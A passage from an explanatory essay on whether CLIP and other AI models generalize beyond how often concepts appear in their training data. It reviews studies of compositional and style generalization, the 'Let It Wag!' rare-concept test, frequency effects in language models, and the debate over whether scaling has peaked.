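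The result about quantity is less surprising than it sounds, because each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other in that experiment. If every square is red, a model can identify squares by their color, and more pictures of red squares won't fix this. The result about variety is more informative. The authors also proved that two combinations per value can be enough for a model to handle unseen combinations if it represents each combination as a sum of its parts, such as "red" plus "square". They found that CLIP does this only partially.

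Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), with the total number of training images fixed, training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on the same ones more often. Every individual value appeared in training, so the study tested new pairings, not new concepts.

These findings complicate the log-linear trend because frequency and variety usually rise together on the web, so part of the apparent effect of frequency may be an effect of variety. Ten thousand pictures of red apples might teach a model less about apples than a thousand pictures of apples in many colors and settings, even though the first set has ten times as many examples.

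### Unfamiliar styles

A model may also have to recognize a familiar object in an unfamiliar style, such as a dog in a sketch when the model was trained only on photographs. Doing so is a form of out-of-distribution generalization, and CLIP's apparent success at it greatly improved its reputation.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP can handle "renditions", such as drawings and paintings, because it saw similar images in training. The researchers labeled 19,000 images from a deduplicated version of LAION-400M and used most of them to train software to separate photographs from renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random images from the same source. On renditions, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. On photographs, the photograph-only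 model was slightly ahead, at 39.7% to 37.0%. Photograph-only models did similarly badly relative to the others at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap.

This strongly supports the view that CLIP's benchmark results depend on what it has seen. But the result concerns styles, and the photograph-only model could have seen thousands of dogs and still struggled with sketches of them. A count for "dog" that combines photographs and drawings would hide the problem. The result is also consistent with some generalization, since 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. But part of that score may come from renditions the filter missed. The researchers set it to be correct about 98% of the time, which would leave about a million images that are not plain photographs.

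Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled both the styles and the objects in the training data. They tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed set of classes after five kinds of training:

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
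| The same, plus sketches of some other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles plus sketches of the test classes themselves | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and other styles improved accuracy on sketches even when the training data contained no sketches. Adding sketches of some of the test classes lowered accuracy slightly. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned to associate sketches with those classes and then predicted them too often. Adding sketches of unrelated objects instead avoided this problem and closed about 70% of the gap between the photograph-only score and the score with sketches of the test classes.

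CLIP can recognize sketches of classes that it has never seen sketched, which counts against the strongest reading of "No 'Zero-Shot'". It still does better when it has seen the class in the same style, and for some styles it recognizes very little without that exposure. On Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles, CLIP recognized 50.7% of doodles when its training data included doodles of the same class, and 1.7% when the data included that class only in other styles.

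## Do the results apply to language models and frontier systems?

All the models that Udandarao and colleagues tested either match images with text or generate images from text. They cite earlier research on language models but did not test any themselves. They suggest that the findings "may also transfer to closed-source datasets", because CLIP models trained on private data from OpenAI and Google also did badly on rare concepts. Many readers nevertheless thought the paper showed where AI as a whole was heading.

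### What other people drew from the paper

Under the headline *Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the demand for data will sooner or later exceed the supply, so AGI will need methods that generalize better. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Marcus granted that current models generalize to some degree and are not look-up tables. His premise that neural networks struggle beyond the space of their training examples goes back to his 1998 work. "No 'Zero-Shot'" gave him new evidence of diminishing returns in image models, but no evidence about AGI.

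In the YouTube video "Has Generative AI Already Peaked?", on the channel Computerphile, the computer scientist Mike Pound brought the paper to a wider audience, explaining its results and what they might mean for larger models. When a user shared the video on Lemmy, a discussion site, one reader concluded that current generative models had peaked and would prove to be a dead end.

On the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, one reader took "No 'Zero-Shot'" to indicate that more data and computing power would not give systems like GPT general reasoning. Another said they now expected AI's risks and benefits to arrive much more slowly than they had before. That reader also cited a paper on whether language models' "emergent" abilities are a mirage, and research on data scaling by the group Epoch AI, so the change of mind was not based only on evidence about CLIP.

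Anyone who concludes from the paper that AI will peak is assuming that language models depend on how often concepts appear in their training data, as CLIP does, and that developers can't find or afford another way to keep improving them.

### Is the finding only about CLIP?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that "No 'Zero-Shot'" had consistently found anything, except "about possibly CLIP", and added that CLIP's severe flaws were to be expected from its contrastive loss.

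A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. CLIP's is contrastive because it compares each image's own caption with the other captions in the same batch. For image *i*, it is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ]

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. CLIP also applies the formula in the other direction, from captions to images.

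Suppose a batch of three contains a photograph of a Cassin's finch, whose similarity is 4 to its own caption and 1 to each of the other two captions, which describe a chair and a cake. The fraction inside the brackets is then about 0.91 and the loss is only 0.10, so CLIP has little left to learn from this photograph. If a house finch replaces the cake and its caption has a similarity of 3.8, the fraction drops to 0.54 and the loss rises to 0.63, which trains CLIP to distinguish the two birds.

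But similar bird species rarely appear in the same training batch. If one caption in a million names a house finch, a batch of 4,096 captions will include one about 0.4% of the time. The LessWrong commenter didn't give a mechanism, but this one could make rare, similar-looking categories especially hard for CLIP.

"No 'Zero-Shot'" partly addresses this objection by also testing 24 image generators, which learn to produce pictures rather than match them with captions. The evidence for these models is weaker, though, and many of them process prompts with a text encoder taken from CLIP. Udandarao and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for any vision-language model, whatever its training objective. They also tested four models trained with CyCLIP or SLIP, but both methods keep the contrastive loss and add other objectives, so these tests can't show what would happen without it.

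Language models don't use a contrastive loss. They learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from their whole vocabulary, so what they learn from a sentence about finches doesn't depend on which other sentences are in the batch. Experiments suggest that frequency still matters for language models, at least for facts, so the contrastive loss is probably not the only reason it matters.

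### "Let It Wag!" and the effect of scale

Even among CLIP models, the results depend heavily on which one is tested. Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a test of 290 rare concepts, by collecting about 130,000 images from the web and checking the labels by hand. They kept only images from after January 2023, to reduce overlap with the training data, and tested 40 CLIP models. Seven of the results are below.

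| Training data | Image network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-L-14 | 428 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B-32 | 151 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L-14 | 428 | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H-14 | 986 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 18.9 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG-14 | 2,540 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
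| WebLI (Google's private data) | SO400M | 877 | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H-14 | 986 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Every model did worse on the rare concepts. The paper describes drops of up to 20 points, but its full results include larger ones, such as a 30-point drop for OpenAI's model.

The four LAION-2B models were trained on the same dataset, so each rare concept was equally rare for all of them. Accuracy still rose from 41.8% to 63.5% as the models grew. Udandarao and colleagues also found that, among high-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet went with 1.58 additional points on "Let It Wag!", and they wrote that these models seem to be closing the gap. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since a model that already gets 80% on ImageNet has less room to improve there. They leave open how a model's size affects the slope of the log-linear trend, which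 we would need to know to forecast how larger models will perform.

The test also measures how well models distinguish similar things, not just how they handle rare ones, since many of its concepts are birds and aircraft that look alike. *LIFT+* (2025), a study of how to adapt such models to uneven data, found that on photographs of 8,142 species, CLIP was highly accurate at naming the kingdom or phylum but poor at naming the species. Also, not all 290 concepts in the test are very rare. The median count is 97.5, but "partridge" has 9,489 counted examples.

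More recent work has raised scores on the test without collecting more pictures. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted training images into clusters of similar pictures and changed how often training drew on each cluster:

*Sᵢ* = *T* · *cᵢ*^0.2 / Σⱼ *cⱼ*^0.2

*T* is the number of images that training uses in one pass, *cᵢ* is the number of images in cluster *i*, and *Sᵢ* is the number that training uses from that cluster. Suppose one cluster has a million images and another has 1,000. Random sampling would draw from the large one 1,000 times as often. With the exponent of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1,000^0.2, or about 4. When a small cluster runs out of images, training repeats them.

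With LAION-400M as the source, this raised a ViT-B-16 model's score on "Let It Wag!" from 31.9% to 42.1% and its ImageNet score from 59.8% to 65.0%, with about 8% more computing time. The comparison model trained on a fixed random half of the images, whereas the new method drew a different half in each pass. That difference probably explains little of the gain, because redrawing a random half added only 0.7 points in a separate test on another dataset. The best score in the study was 52.0%, well below the 71.9% in the table, but the models were also much smaller.

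Ghosh and co-authors, including Udandarao, got a smaller gain, from 5.1% to 7.5%, by balancing the concepts in each batch of a short training run.

Frequency matters in these experiments, since both methods work by showing the model rare things more often. But Liang and colleagues gained ten points by changing the proportions of existing pictures, so improving on rare concepts doesn't always require exponentially more data from the web.

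### Facts and procedures in language models

Researchers had found frequency effects in language models before the CLIP study. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. When the researchers retrained a model without the relevant documents for some questions, its accuracy on those questions fell. This experiment is better causal evidence than comparing different concepts within already trained models.

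Razeghi, Logan and colleagues reported a similar pattern for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022). In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. A model with a reliable way to multiply wouldn't show such a gap, so these models probably relied heavily on familiarity with particular numbers.

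Recalling facts and applying procedures should depend on training-data frequency in different ways. Nobody can work out the birthplace of an obscure poet from the birthplaces of other poets, so that fact has to be in the model's training data or prompt. But a model that has learned how to calculate slope can find the slope of the line through (3, 17) and (8, 52) by dividing 35 by 5, even if that exact question never appeared in its training data. The method may appear in thousands of textbooks and programs, so counting the numbers in the question would not measure how common the method is.

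Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated which documents in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens (words or parts of words) most influenced the models' answers. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The influential documents for these problems often showed how to reach a solution with formulas or code.

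This is good evidence that models can carry a method from one problem to another, though only for simple problems. The models still depend on their training data. A method that is rare in that data might be as hard to learn as a rare bird, and Ruis and colleagues did not measure how accuracy changes with the number of documents that demonstrate a method.

Training a model to reason weakens its dependence on familiar material but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that language models do better on tasks and answers that are more probable in their training data. In 2024 they repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to work through problems step by step before answering (*When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?*). o1 did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming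 an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better, and needed fewer steps, when the example or task was more probable.

Later experiments suggest that models can learn some reasoning skills from procedural data instead of web text. Procedural data consists of examples that a simple program generates, and it contains no facts about the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of procedural data improve different skills in following algorithms. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on such data learned more from ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics. Developers can generate as much of this data as they want, but it can't teach a model facts such as where a poet was born.

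A prompt can supply missing information too. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern Branwen considers it an unsolved puzzle why pretraining takes so much data when neural networks seem roughly as efficient as people in narrower comparisons. One of Branwen's examples is an experiment in which language models learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. How often that language appeared in pretraining would be a poor guide to how well a model translates it with the book in its prompt.

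### Do exponential costs mean that progress stops?

Even if language models followed the log-linear trend exactly, that would not imply a peak in their performance. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that returns to scale are very poor and explains why companies might still pay for more scale.

Ord's main example is a chart from OpenAI's release of o1. Accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rises in a straight line against computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. He also cites OpenAI's 2020 study of language models, in which halving the error in predicting text took about a million times as much computing power. The data required grew with the 11th power of accuracy (one divided by the error), so halving the error would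 take 2¹¹, or about 2,000, times as much.

Steady progress can be compatible with these requirements. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power behind leading models was growing fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third each year. Together these multiply effective computing power by 12 each year, slightly more than a tenfold increase. If a model gained 10 points on some test with each tenfold increase, it would gain almost 11 points a year. Inputs can't grow at this rate forever, but Ord points out that companies had a lot of room to increase spending, and that the economic benefits might grow much faster than test scores. An AI system that could do a large share of human work would justify enormous spending.

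Accuracy also has an upper limit, so the amount of data needed to approach it is finite, though it may still be large. The largest model trained on LAION-400M in the original study gained about 5.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency and averaged 76.7% on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 examples. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 180 times as many examples, or 180,000 to 1.8 million per concept.

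That calculation shows where the economic reply is weakest. A company can buy more chips, but a million captioned photographs of one obscure beetle may not exist. Ord's argument is mostly about computing power, while the CLIP paper is about the number of examples of particular things. More computing power helps with rare things only if it can replace the missing examples.

In some fields, software can check a proof or run a program, so developers can create new training material without finding more of it on the web. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. A model can also spend longer on each answer, trying several approaches and checking them. A LessWrong commenter argued in 2024 that systems able to judge and repeat their own work wouldn't need much more progress from pretraining. Synthetic pictures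 are a harder case, because a generator that has never learned what an object looks like can't draw reliable examples of it.

These routes also take a lot of computing power or data. Ord notes that o1's accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the computing power used to answer, as it did with the computing power used in training. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that models have made little clear progress in how much they learn from each example, and have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, much of it made for the purpose. So Marcus was right that these systems need a great deal of data, but developers have found more ways to supply it than he allowed for.

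### Did generative AI peak in 2024?

The forecast that generative AI had peaked in 2024 was wrong. In September of that year, five months after the paper came out, OpenAI released o1, which did much better than earlier models on the unusual tasks that McCoy and colleagues used. In 2026 Patel still described AI models as improving and asked where the improvement came from.

The progress of newer models doesn't test the log-linear trend. A model could solve difficult mathematics problems and still fail to recognize a Cassin's finch. A test would have to compare the models' scores with how often the relevant concepts occur in their training data, which leading developers rarely make public. The models also differ from CLIP in size, training method and how long they take to answer.
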